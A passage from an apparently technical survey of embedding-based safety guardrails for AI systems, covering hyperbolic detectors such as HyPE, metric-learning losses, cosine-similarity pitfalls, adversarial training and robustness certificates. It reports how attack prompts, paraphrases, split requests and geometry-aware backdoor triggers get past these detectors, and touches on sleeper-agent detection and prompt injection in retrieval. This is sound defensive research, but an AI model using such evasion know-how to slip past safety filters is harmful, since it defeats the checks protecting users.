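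| Weight on evasion (λ) | Recall | Attack prompts that got through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 65% |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 82% |
| 1 | 0.12 | 88% |

Maljkovic and colleagues reply that a high λ changes the prompts so much that they lose most or all of their harmful meaning. They conclude that HyPE "reliably detects adversarial prompts as long as they retain their malicious intent". In the notation of the first section, the attack prompts are now in the accepted set A but no longer in U, the set of inputs that serve the attacker.

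This could well be right. If so, a recall of 0.12 makes HyPE look much worse than it is, because a detector shouldn't block text that no longer asks for anything harmful. But the strength of the evidence still needs to be assessed.

The appendix tracks one violent target prompt through all six values of λ. At λ = 0, the attack has already turned the prompt into a string of word fragments, which still include references to blood and bodies. At λ = 1, the fragments refer to a shack, a clan and people under guard. The paper also shows a selection of generated images, which look less harmful as λ rises, but it gives no harm score from a separate judge at any λ. The team used NudeNet, a nudity detector, to count exposed body parts in generated images, but only for a different attack that alters embeddings inside the model. HyPE reduced the count to zero in that test.

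### What an independent measure of harm would decide

The attack measured similarity to the target by the cosine between HySAC embeddings, which mostly compares their directions. The best possible result is therefore text whose embedding points in the same direction as the harmful prompt's but is closer to the centre. HySAC learned to put the safe version of the prompt there, and it turns an unsafe search into a safe one by moving the embedding straight inwards. So the attack was partly looking for text that HySAC embeds as a safe counterpart of the original, and it isn't surprising that much of what it found looks harmless.

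A real attacker would care about the resulting image, and would look for prompts that HySAC mistakenly places near the centre even though they still produce a harmful one. The attack could not favour such prompts because its search used neither images nor a second model to judge meaning. It also ran for only ten iterations. Its failure to preserve harm is therefore weak evidence that a better search would fail too.

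Someone could settle this by generating an image from every attack prompt and having people, or a classifier unrelated to HySAC, rate the images without knowing λ. They would then measure the share of all attempts that both pass the detector and produce a harmful image. If that share is close to zero at every λ, the reply is correct for this attack. If half of the accepted prompts at λ = 0.5 still produced harmful images, about a third of all attempts would succeed, and the reply would be wrong.

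Even a low success rate could matter, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The evaluation would also need a control that generates images from the λ = 0 prompts with HyPE switched off. These prompts are already mostly fragments. If their images are rarely harmful, the search itself ruined the prompts, and the experiment provides little evidence for or against HyPE.

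Another test in the same paper makes me-too attacks of this garbled kind look like the wrong worry.

Here a language model paraphrased the harmful prompts in ordinary sentences, checking each attempt against the detector. At the milder of two settings, HyPE's recall on ViSU was 0.67, and 51% of the I2P* prompts got through. At the stronger setting, recall was 0.58 and 65% got through. HyPE again did better than the other detectors, which let through at least 72% of the I2P* prompts at the milder setting and 81% at the stronger one. Nobody rated these paraphrases for harm either, but the method is meant to preserve meaning, so the results count against the idea that a prompt must lose its harmful content to pass.

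HyPE's companion tool, HyPS, rewrites blocked prompts by removing or replacing the harmful words. HyPE classified between 65% and 85% of the rewritten ViSU prompts as harmless, depending on the method. In an image search on a different dataset, with ordinary CLIP choosing the images, the top result was safe for only about 49% of the rewritten prompts and for none of the originals. Because the datasets differ, the gap doesn't measure HyPE's error, but it is a good reason to check the rewrites with something other than HyPE.

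### Does the curvature cause the gains?

HyPE measures distance from the centre, so, by the argument in the previous section, the hyperbolic formula doesn't affect its decisions once the embeddings are fixed. If curvature helps, it must do so through HySAC's training.

Maljkovic and colleagues compared HyPE with a Euclidean detector that draws a ball around harmless prompts in ordinary CLIP's embedding space. HyPE's F1 was 0.98. The Euclidean detector's was 0.66, slightly below the 0.67 that blocking every prompt would have scored, since half the test set is harmful. The paper reports the Euclidean detector's precision as 0.08, which must be a misprint, because a recall of 0.96 and an F1 of 0.66 imply a precision of about 0.50. At that precision, the detector blocked about 95% of harmless prompts.

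The comparison changes two things at once, because ordinary CLIP had neither the hyperbolic space nor the training on safe and unsafe pairs. CLIP's space still contains information about harm. Among each prompt's five nearest neighbours, 78% had the same label as the prompt, against 91% in HySAC's space. A single ball is a poor way to extract that information from CLIP, which never learned to arrange prompts by distance from a centre.

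Poppi and colleagues ran better controls. The table shows how often each model, given an unsafe caption, ranked the right safe image first.

| Model | Space | Trained to put unsafe content farther out | Right safe image first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Euclidean | no | 2.0% |
| Safe-CLIP | Euclidean | no | 8.0% |
| Safe-CLIP, hyperbolic version | hyperbolic | no | 5.1% |
| HySAC without the safety cones | hyperbolic | no | 1.4% |
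| HySAC, Euclidean version | Euclidean | yes | 2.1% |
| HySAC | hyperbolic | yes | 30.5% |

Curvature alone isn't enough. Without the cones that link safe images to unsafe captions, HySAC does no better than CLIP, and moving Safe-CLIP into hyperbolic space made it slightly worse.

The best evidence that curvature is necessary is that the Euclidean version of HySAC, trained with the same kinds of loss, failed to separate safe from unsafe content by distance. But this version kept the hyperbolic model's settings, which may not have suited it. It also did worse at ordinary search than the original CLIP (32.8% against 36.8%), which suggests that its training went badly in general.

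The cones are one likely cause of the failure. The Euclidean version uses a half-angle of arcsin(K/‖q‖) with the same K, so at κ = 1 its cones are about half as wide as HySAC's for an embedding of the same length. When Poppi and colleagues halved the width of HySAC's cones, its score dropped from 30.5% to 7.8%. A Euclidean encoder could partly compensate by using shorter embeddings, so this doesn't prove that the cones caused the failure, but the comparison needs repeating with settings tuned for Euclidean space.

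A similar comparison in image recognition shows how much the baseline matters. Moreira, Costeira and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperbolic vs Euclidean Embeddings in Few-Shot Learning*, studied models that have to recognise a new class of image from one or five examples. Earlier papers had found a large advantage for hyperbolic space. Moreira and colleagues noticed that the hyperbolic embeddings mostly gathered at the largest radius the software allowed. They showed why this is likely in a space with many dimensions. For a hyperbolic ball of radius r in D dimensions, the ratio of volume V to surface area S satisfies

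V/S ≤ r/D,

so as D grows, almost all the volume ends up near the surface. If every embedding has the same radius, the hyperbolic distance between two of them depends only on the angle, and a Euclidean model can do the same job by scaling all its embeddings to one length.

They built that model, and with one example per class and 1,024 dimensions, it recognised birds with 67.9% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the best hyperbolic model and 55.6% for the Euclidean baseline used in earlier papers. Across 16 combinations of dataset, number of examples and dimension, it beat the best hyperbolic model in 12 and trailed by at most 0.3 percentage points in the other four, so nearly all of the apparent benefit of curvature had come from comparing hyperbolic models with a weak baseline.

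This result doesn't carry over directly to HyPE, because the radius held almost no information in those image models, while HyPE's decision depends on it alone. But it does show that a fair test of HyPE would need, as a control, a Euclidean encoder with the same safety data, its own tuned settings and a learned radius.

*HPS*, a small and unreviewed code repository, describes a control of this kind for a different type of detector, classifiers that read the internal activations of the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Two of the classifiers are identical except that one also receives the coordinate that places an activation in hyperbolic space, √(1/k + ‖x‖²), where x is the activation and k sets the curvature. According to the README, the two perform equally well, a plain linear classifier detects harm best, and strong curvature makes detection worse. It also reports that curvature helped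 with a different task, finding other prompts in the same category of harm, which fits the usual argument that hyperbolic space represents hierarchies well. The README gives no figures, so these results are suggestive at most.

### When curvature helps the attacker

Curvature can also create weaknesses. *Geometry-Aware Backdoor Attacks* (Baheri, 2025), a workshop paper, examines backdoors, where an attacker corrupts some of the training data so that a model misbehaves whenever a hidden trigger appears. The argument relies on how distances in the Poincaré ball stretch near its edge. If a point is a gap δ from the edge and moves outwards by a small straight-line step s, it moves a hyperbolic distance of at least s/δ. A step of 0.005 covers a hyperbolic distance of about 0.013 when the point is halfway to the edge, but about 0.70 when it is at 0.99. Near the edge, a trigger can therefore move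 an embedding a long hyperbolic distance with almost no straight-line change. A monitor can detect this movement by measuring hyperbolic rather than straight-line change.

The mathematics is sound, but the experimental evidence is weak. On a collection of newsgroup posts, the geometry-aware attack succeeded 97.0% of the time and a simpler one 62.7%, but Baheri had artificially placed the posts at chosen distances from the centre. The geometry-aware attack also worked almost as well near the centre (93%) as near the edge (97%), so the stretching near the edge can't account for most of its success.

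*Angular Gradient Sign Method* (Jo, Yang and Kim, 2026) describes an attack that needs no access to the training data. It makes small changes to an image to fool a hyperbolic model, mainly by altering the direction of the embedding. On a standard 100-class image set, the model's accuracy was 53.4% without an attack, 19.7% under a standard one-step attack and 13.9% under the new one. Jo and colleagues also split the standard attack's effect on the embedding into two parts. The change in direction alone cut accuracy to 25.6%, while the change in distance from the centre had no effect.

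The experiments didn't include an attack on a matching Euclidean model, so the results don't show that hyperbolic models are easier to fool than Euclidean ones. On a simpler dataset with ten classes, training on attacked images raised a smaller model's accuracy under the new attack from 8.3% to 51.1% but lowered its accuracy on clean images by about 2.5 percentage points.

In Jo and colleagues' image classifier, an embedding could move towards or away from the centre without changing the predicted class. This matters for HyPE because it ignores direction and treats a move towards the centre as a move towards safety. HySAC, unlike the image classifier, was trained to make that true, but its training covers only the kinds of examples in ViSU. Poppi and colleagues themselves say that HySAC offers no guarantee of success and may sometimes fail to redirect unsafe content.

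## How training decides what counts as close

HySAC places unsafe captions far from the centre because its training penalized any other arrangement. Ordinary text encoders learn their distances in much the same way, through metric learning, which uses examples that someone has marked as similar or different.

The simplest version uses pairs. Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, introduced a contrastive loss, a number that training tries to make small. Up to a constant factor, a pair at distance d contributes

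d² if the two examples are similar, and max(0, m − d)² if they are different.

With a margin m of 1, a similar pair at distance 0.3 adds 0.09 to the loss, and a dissimilar pair at the same distance adds 0.49. A dissimilar pair at 1.2 adds nothing because its distance exceeds the margin.

*FaceNet* (2015), a paper on face recognition, uses triplets instead. Each triplet has an anchor a, a positive p of the same kind and a negative n of another kind, and the loss is

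max(0, ‖φ(a) − φ(p)‖² − ‖φ(a) − φ(n)‖² + α),

where α is the margin. For the bank's guardrail, the anchor might be a question about card limits, the positive a paraphrase of it, and the negative a request for a phishing email. If the squared distances are 0.5 and 0.6 and α is 0.2, the loss is 0.1. Training adjusts the encoder to pull the paraphrase in or push the phishing request out until the loss is zero.

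Many current text encoders compare one positive with several negatives at once:

loss = −ln( e^(s₊/T) / (e^(s₊/T) + Σ e^(sᵢ/T)) ),

where s₊ is the anchor's cosine similarity to the positive, each sᵢ is its similarity to a negative, and T is a temperature. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, train search encoders this way, with one relevant passage and seven irrelevant ones per query and T = 0.01.

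### Negatives, temperature and length

Most negatives don't help train the encoder. A phishing request, for example, is so unlike a cake recipe that the triplet loss is zero from the start. *FaceNet* therefore calls it crucial to select hard triplets. It used semi-hard negatives, which *Deep Metric Learning via Facility Location* (2016) describes as examples farther from the anchor than the positive is, but only slightly. Finding enough of them took batches of about 1,800 images. *Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning* (Wu, Manmatha and colleagues, 2017) concluded that choosing examples matters as much as the loss function.

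For a guardrail, a useful hard negative pair would be "write a phishing email" and "how do I report a phishing email?". If the training data contains no such pairs, the loss can reach zero while the encoder still places these two prompts close together. *RerouteGuard* (2026), a guardrail for systems that route each query to one of several language models, gives extra weight to negative pairs that its classifier gets wrong.

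The temperature controls how much of the push each negative receives. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) gives negative i's share as e^(sᵢ/T) divided by the sum of that term over all the negatives. If there are two negatives, with similarities sᵢ of 0.7 and 0.5, the closer one gets 55% of the push at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.1 and practically all of it at T = 0.01. A low temperature therefore separates near neighbours and spreads embeddings evenly over the space, but it also pushes away paraphrases that the training procedure has treated as different. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) calls this trade-off the uniformity-tolerance dilemma. This temperature changes where the encoder puts each text, unlike Qiu and Li's, which only rescales a finished detector's scores.

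*FaceNet* also fixes the length of every embedding at 1, so no two embeddings can be more than 2 apart. Without this limit, an encoder can reduce the loss just by scaling up all the embeddings. In the triplet above, doubling them turns the squared distances 0.5 and 0.6 into 2.0 and 2.4, and the loss falls from 0.1 to zero, even though the phishing request is no better separated from the customer questions relative to the scale of the embeddings.

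### What the loss leaves out

The triplet loss requires only that one distance exceed another by a margin. The loss with a temperature depends only on differences between similarities, so adding 0.2 to every similarity doesn't change it. Training therefore gives no fixed meaning to an absolute similarity, and Alanova and colleagues had to find their threshold of 0.66 by testing.

These formulas have no term for C(x), the attacker's effort. The margin α separates examples in the training set, which can't include a rewording that nobody has written yet. Two encoders could therefore both reach zero loss and still put that rewording on opposite sides of a guardrail's threshold. Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) make the related point, in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, that a ranking loss allows any rearrangement of the space that keeps the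 positive ahead of the negatives, including one that damages what the encoder had learned before.

### Identical predictions, different cosines

In some models, training doesn't determine which items are similar. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear recommender systems, which predict how much a user will like an item from the dot product of their two embeddings. One common way to train such a system penalizes only prediction errors and the size of the combined model. Multiplying a coordinate of every item by 3 and dividing the same coordinate of every user by 3 then changes the cosine similarities between items but not the predictions or the loss.

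Take two items and one user, with two coordinates each:

| Rescaling | Item 1 | Item 2 | User | Predicted scores | Cosine between items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| First coordinate of items × 3 | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (0.67, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |
| Second coordinate of items × 3 | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | (2, 0.33) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 |

The three models perform equally well on every measure used in training, yet the items are unrelated in the first, very similar in the second and nearly opposite in the third. For one version of the model, Steck and colleagues found a rescaling that makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero, which they call "a quite bizarre result".

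Whether cosine similarities are unique depends on the training objective. They are unique if training penalizes the size of the user and item embeddings separately, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of similarity. They suggest training on cosine similarity directly. Their proof covers only linear models, but they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems.

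Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from normalizing embeddings only after training. If training keeps every embedding at length one, as it does for CLIP and the usual sentence encoders, most rescalings would break that constraint. Bouhsine's proof has a gap, because rescaling the two items in the table after they are scaled to length one can produce (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Both still have length one, but their cosine has risen from 0 to 0.5. The argument does hold for many items pointing in varied directions, so this ambiguity probably doesn't affect most guardrails built on sentence encoders. It is more of a concern when a developer takes a language model's internal activations, which were not trained for cosine comparison, and normalizes them afterwards.

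### Why closeness to safe examples can mislead

Even with a well-trained encoder, a guardrail can fail because of its reference point. The bank's guardrail measured cosine distance from a typical safe text. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested a rule of this form on language models' responses. The rule averages the embeddings of responses known to be safe, then scores a new response by its cosine similarity to that average. Zanbaghi and colleagues had proposed such a score in 2025 for detecting sleeper agents, models that misbehave when they see a hidden trigger. In their work, the triggered responses were on different topics from the safe ones, which makes detection easier.

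Kadadekar wanted to hold the topic fixed, so the audit kept only BeaverTails prompts that had both safe and unsafe responses, and only PKU-SafeRLHF pairs in which one response to a prompt was safe and the other wasn't. People had labelled the responses in both collections for safety. A third collection, Aegis 2.0, was labelled by a jury of language models and didn't match safe and unsafe responses by prompt, so Kadadekar treats it as secondary evidence. Two of the four encoders were sentence encoders, and the other two averaged the activations of Qwen language models.

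The comparison method used the same embeddings but scored each response along the direction from the average unsafe response to the average safe one. The table gives the range of AUC across the four encoders. An AUC above 0.5 means safe responses tend to score higher than unsafe ones.

| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the safe average | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
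| Safe average minus unsafe average | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
| Response length alone | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve features of style | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Trained linear classifier | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

On the two human-labelled collections, similarity to the safe average scored between 0.457 and 0.545, which is close to guessing, while the safe-minus-unsafe direction scored between 0.588 and 0.738. On Aegis, unsafe responses were usually closer to the safe average than safe responses were. Similarity to the safe average also did worse than the style features, such as punctuation and word length, with every encoder on every collection. The embeddings clearly contain information about safety, and on the human-labelled data the Qwen activations contain at least as much as the sentence embeddings, even though Kadadekar normalized the activations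 after training.

#### The proof

Let μₛ be the average safe embedding and μᵤ the average unsafe one, where every individual embedding has length one. We can write μₛ as a·v, where v has length one and a is between 0 and 1. An embedding's score is its dot product with v, so the average score of safe responses is a.

Now suppose each unsafe embedding is v with probability (1 + b)/2 and −v with probability (1 − b)/2. Their average is b·v, so unsafe responses score b on average, and safe responses score a − b higher. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.2, safe responses score 0.4 higher on average. If b is 0.9 instead, they score 0.3 lower, so unsafe responses look safer. The safe examples are the same in both cases, so a developer can't use them to determine which case applies, no matter how many there are.

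If each example's score is the dot product of its embedding with the safe-minus-unsafe direction, μₛ − μᵤ, the average safe score exceeds the average unsafe score by ‖μₛ − μᵤ‖². This difference can't be negative, but the AUC can still be poor.

The unsafe distribution in the proof is artificial, but the measurements show a similar effect in real text. Safe and unsafe answers to the same question share a subject, and in Kadadekar's data the cosine similarity between their average embeddings ranged from 0.825 to 0.999. The safe average therefore points mainly towards what the two have in common, and unsafe responses can lie further along that direction.

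#### Unlabelled examples and false alarms

A developer who has no labelled unsafe responses could subtract the average of ordinary, unlabelled responses from the average of safe ones. If a share π of the unlabelled responses is unsafe, the result is π(μₛ − μᵤ), where μₛ and μᵤ are the safe and unsafe averages. This vector has the right direction but gets shorter as unsafe responses become rarer. The method reached an AUC of 0.563 to 0.710 when between 29% and 57% of the unlabelled responses were unsafe, and 0.460 to 0.563 when 5% were. Replacing the unlabelled responses with 80 to 634 labelled unsafe ones raised the AUC to between 0.571 and 0.791. An operator whose traffic is nearly all harmless would do better to label a few hundred unsafe examples than to collect more safe ones.

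Kadadekar also set thresholds to accept about 5% of unsafe responses. At those thresholds on PKU-SafeRLHF, scoring by similarity to the safe average accepted 4% to 6% of safe responses, and scoring along the safe-minus-unsafe direction accepted 15% to 26%. On BeaverTails, even the better method accepted less than 10% of safe responses. A guardrail that blocks over 90% of safe responses is useless, and Kadadekar recommends these scores only as diagnostics.

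On the human-labelled collections, a simple detector given only the prompt, not the response, reached an AUC of 0.679 to 0.831 before the prompts were matched and 0.500 to 0.548 afterwards. Some guardrails that appear to recognise unsafe answers may therefore be responding to risky questions.

The paper's conclusion applies only to cosine similarity with a single average of safe examples. It doesn't rule out ordinary classifiers, methods that model the spread of safe examples, or encoders trained for safety, such as HyPE's, which was trained on unsafe captions. Kadadekar used only English data and measured no attacks.

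### Scores that hold up across encoders

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HoloAegis*, show how much better distance can work with references on both sides. Their guardrail leaves a sentence encoder unchanged, sorts safe and unsafe training texts into up to 300 clusters each, and keeps the cluster centres as anchors. For a prompt with embedding q, it takes the k = 10 nearest anchors on one side and computes

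U = −T · ln( (1/k) Σ e^((q·a − 1)/T) ),

where a runs over those anchors and T is 0.05. With a single anchor, U is just the cosine distance. With ten, it is a kind of average in which the nearest anchors count most. The safety score is U for the unsafe anchors minus U for the safe ones, so a prompt scores well if it is far from known harmful texts and near known harmless ones.

On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the AUC was between 0.957 and 0.961 with four different encoders. In a direct comparison on three benchmarks, the method tied with WildGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters, on ToxicChat (0.962 against 0.963) and beat it on the harmful requests of HarmBench (0.987 against 0.789). These results are impressive for a screening method whose anchors take up 3.2 megabytes and that checks a prompt in about 11 milliseconds.

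It did badly on XSTest, which contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Its AUC there was 0.731 with 30 anchors and fell to 0.625 with more, against 0.982 for WildGuard. Passing uncertain prompts to WildGuard raised the XSTest score to 0.94 but lowered the HarmBench score to 0.84.

Both papers use a MiniLM sentence encoder. With it, HoloAegis scored 0.957 on ToxicChat, while Kadadekar's safe-minus-unsafe direction scored 0.588 on BeaverTails. HoloAegis has many more reference points, but the tasks also differ. HoloAegis classifies prompts, and a prompt's subject is a strong clue to whether it is harmful, whereas Kadadekar compared answers to the same prompt. HoloAegis scored 0.769 on BeaverTails prompts.

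The September 2026 version of the HoloAegis paper also retracts a mathematical claim. The first version bounded how far a score could shift by averaging out noise over all the reference texts. Li and colleagues now point out that the score uses only the nearest few texts, so the noise doesn't average out. They replace the bound with a conjecture that anchors make the score shift less than the full set of texts would, by a ratio of about 0.44 + 0.23√(k/K), where K is the number of anchors. This formula seems to be wrong too, because it rises with k/K, while the ratio they measured at K = 300 falls from 0.660 when k/K is 0.017 to 0.482 when it is 0.333. The measurements do support the simpler claim that anchors reduce the shift.

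Neither version of the claim covers an attacker who is trying to evade the detector. When Li and colleagues replaced characters in the prompts with lookalikes, as in "h4ck", at a rate of 25%, AUC fell from 0.958 to 0.881, but they hadn't designed the substitutions to beat the detector. They acknowledge that an attacker could infer where the anchors are. They propose replacing the anchors periodically, but leave this to future work.

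Four encoders gave nearly the same AUC on ToxicChat, which is good evidence that the separation isn't an accident of one encoder's training, but very weak evidence of resistance to attack. AUC averages over a fixed set of texts, while the attack cost K depends on the successful text that takes the least effort, which may be nothing like the average. If the four encoders make similar mistakes, a single rewording might get past all of them.

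Kira and colleagues tested two image-search models that recognise where a photograph was taken. The models have different designs on top of the same kind of image network. Averaged over four benchmarks, they put a correct match first for 84% and 88% of photographs. The researchers then let an attacker with full knowledge of the model change each colour value by at most 1/255 of its range, which is too little to see. Under this attack, neither model put a correct match first for more than 0.2% of photographs on any benchmark.

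Detection can also vary widely from one attack to another. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a guardrail that runs a classifier on text embeddings, caught all 60 prompts with a machine-generated jailbreak suffix but none of 60 prompts that split a harmful request into parts. Lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 caught all the split requests, with no false positives among 2,000 harmless prompts. This is an easy improvement, though only against a fixed set of attacks.

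### Training encoders to resist attack

Developers can make the loss account for attacks through adversarial training, which adds attacks to the training data. At each step, an algorithm looks for a small change to an example that fools the current encoder, and the encoder then trains on the changed example.

In *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019) added the triplet loss to this process. They had noticed that an attack moves an image's embedding away from its true class and into another. In their triplets, the anchor is an attacked image, the positive is a clean image of the same class, and the negative is the nearest clean image of another class in a batch. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, an undefended model got 95.0% of clean images right and none under attack. Under the strongest attack they tested, the best earlier method they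 compared got 46.0% right and theirs got 50.0%, so half the attacked images still fooled their model. It got 86.2% of clean images right. Their method also improved accuracy under several types of attack that the training hadn't used.

Later work moved from classifying images to searching by distance. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (2021) applied adversarial training to pairs and triplets, and *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification* (2025) adapted it to recognising people who were not in the training data.

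Text needs a different measure of a small change. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) count changed characters in *Robustness in Both Domains*. They train CLIP's text encoder so that the embedding of a caption with one altered character stays close to the original model's embedding of the unaltered caption. In sorting news articles by subject, accuracy under a one-character attack rose from 44.5% to 63.3%, and accuracy on clean text barely changed. They left out attacks that replace whole words because these often alter the meaning. But an attacker rephrasing a harmful request has no reason to change only single characters.

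Tamber and colleagues report a rough measure of the effort an attack takes. They edited passages irrelevant to a search query until the encoder ranked one first, trying 256 candidate edits at each step for up to 512 steps. The table compares an encoder with ordinary training to one trained against several attacks at once. Failed attacks count as 512 steps.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Combined adversarial training |
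|---|---|---|
| Simple character and word edits | 62.7 steps, 99.7% succeed | 163 steps, 93.5% succeed |
| Swaps guided by the encoder's gradients | 16.2 steps, 100% succeed | 24.2 steps, 100% succeed |
| Swaps proposed by a language model | 33.9 steps, 100% succeed | 44.0 steps, 100% succeed |
| Inserting an unrelated sentence | 31.2% succeed | 10.4% succeed |

The two encoders are about equally good at ordinary search, with quality scores of 57.0 and 57.7, so a standard benchmark wouldn't show that one takes 2.6 times as many simple edits to fool. At 256 candidates per step, the attacker has to test about 42,000 candidates on average instead of 16,000. Unlike a penalty on distance, this is work the attacker has to do, although a better search might need far fewer candidates. The success test doesn't check whether the edited passage is still readable, so an attacker who needs readable text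 might have a harder time.

Resistance to one attack often failed to carry over to another. Training against simple edits alone raised the number of steps those edits took to 161 but lowered the success rate of inserted sentences only from 31.2% to 29.5%. Training the encoder to score paraphrases alike did almost nothing against simple edits (62.0 steps). This is discouraging for guardrails, since paraphrasing is an obvious way to get past one and training on paraphrases is a natural defense. Tamber and colleagues didn't test paraphrasing as an attack, so this training might still help against it. *CDAE* (2026) finds that sentence encoders don't reliably keep an embedding stable when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, and adds a small network on top of the encoder to correct for this.

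Training a model to resist attacks can lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Kira and colleagues retrained their two place-recognition models with a ranking loss on attacked photographs, plus a term that keeps each attacked photograph's embedding near the original model's embedding of the clean version. Under changes of up to 2/255, the retrained models ranked a correct match first 46% and 50% of the time, up from zero. On clean photographs, accuracy fell from 84% to 72% and from 88% to 74%. Retraining without the extra term gave similar accuracy at 2/255, but accuracy on clean photographs fell about ten points further. At 8/255, twice the largest change used in training, the retrained models were right at most 6.4% of the time on any benchmark.

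Some embedding methods do hold up without such training. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) defends systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, where an attacker may have hidden instructions. It uses embeddings to favour the text most relevant to the user's question, and it needs no training and doesn't try to detect attacks. Of the defences compared in the paper, it was the only one that remained usable against a fully adaptive attacker. What these encoders learned to measure is also much closer to relevance than to harmfulness.

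## Robustness certificates and the distance they are stated in

Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool with the attacks it trained on, but often leaves it vulnerable to others. A robustness certificate covers every attack within its radius, including those nobody has tried. The radius is a distance, such as the change in pixel values or the number of replaced words, and the certificate is of little use if real attacks exceed it.

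### How randomized smoothing works

The standard analysis of randomized smoothing, a method that adds a certificate to an existing image classifier, comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose there are two classes and the winner would get a share p of the votes in the long run. The answer then stays the same for every change to the image with an L2 length below

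R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. The L2 length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

To see why, note that shifting the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Of all the classifiers that give the winner a share p before the shift, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. The winner's share afterwards is

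Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example, a shift of length 0.3 leaves the winner with 75% of the votes in this worst case, and a shift of 0.64 leaves it with half. Every other classifier gives the winner at least as many votes after the same shift, so no shift shorter than 0.64 can change the answer. Cohen and colleagues also proved that σ and the vote shares alone are not enough to certify a larger radius.

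The software has to estimate p from a finite number of copies. If all 1,000 copies get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 at σ = 0.5. More copies would raise the radius slowly, and there is always a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

Certifying larger radii also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the smoothed classifier with noise level σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of images correctly, and 49% correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. For a radius of 3, the best noise level was σ = 1, at which the classifier labelled 44% of images correctly, and only 12% correctly with a certified radius of at least 3.

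### Converting a radius to another norm

When pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 radius of 0.5 allows every value in a 224 × 224 colour image to change by about a third of one grey level. Such an image has 150,528 values, so changing each by ε gives an L2 length of ε√150,528, or about 388ε, which equals 0.5 when ε is about 0.0013. If fewer values change, each can change more. The same radius allows a change of 127 of the 255 levels in one value, about 13 levels in each of a hundred values, or about 4 levels in each of a thousand.

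Image files usually store values as whole levels, so the smallest change that affects every value moves each one by one level. That change has an L2 length of 1.52, which this certificate doesn't cover. The previous section described attacks limited to one level per value that cut the accuracy of two place-recognition models from over 80% to almost nothing.

The L∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single value. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) converts an L2 radius to an L∞ radius by dividing it by √d, where d is the number of values. Choosing a different kind of noise wouldn't help much. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that, for several families of noise, the largest certifiable L∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, and that Gaussian noise is already close to the best available.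 *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) proves that the noise needed for a fixed L∞ radius grows with d until it obscures the image.

Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise. Averaging a 4 × 4 block of pixels divides independent noise by four, so an image with four times as many pixels on each side can tolerate about four times the noise and have an L2 radius four times as large. But √d is also four times as large, so the guarantee per pixel does not change.

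Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, criticise how researchers present certificates. One of their theorems covers the case where the certificate is stated in one norm and the attacker minimises another, for any pair of norms. An L2 certificate guarantees the same radius against an attacker who minimises the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), because a change's L2 length is never more than its L1 length. If the attacker minimises an Lp norm with p greater than 2, the guaranteed radius shrinks.

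The obvious remedy is to state the certificate in terms of what the attacker can change. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds noise only to the features of network traffic that an attacker controls. If the attacker controlled 16 of 100 features, an L2 radius of 4ε would cover changes of up to ε to each of the 16, whereas covering all 100 would take a radius of 10ε. The certificate wouldn't apply to changes in the other 84 features, but this attacker can't make those changes.

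Image certificates have become much easier to scale since 2019, but the usual radii are still small. *LipNeXt* (2026), which extends another kind of certificate to models with billions of parameters, tests on ImageNet at L2 radii of 36/255 and 1. A perturbation of the smaller size, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, changes each value by less than a tenth of a grey level.

### Certified digits that people read differently

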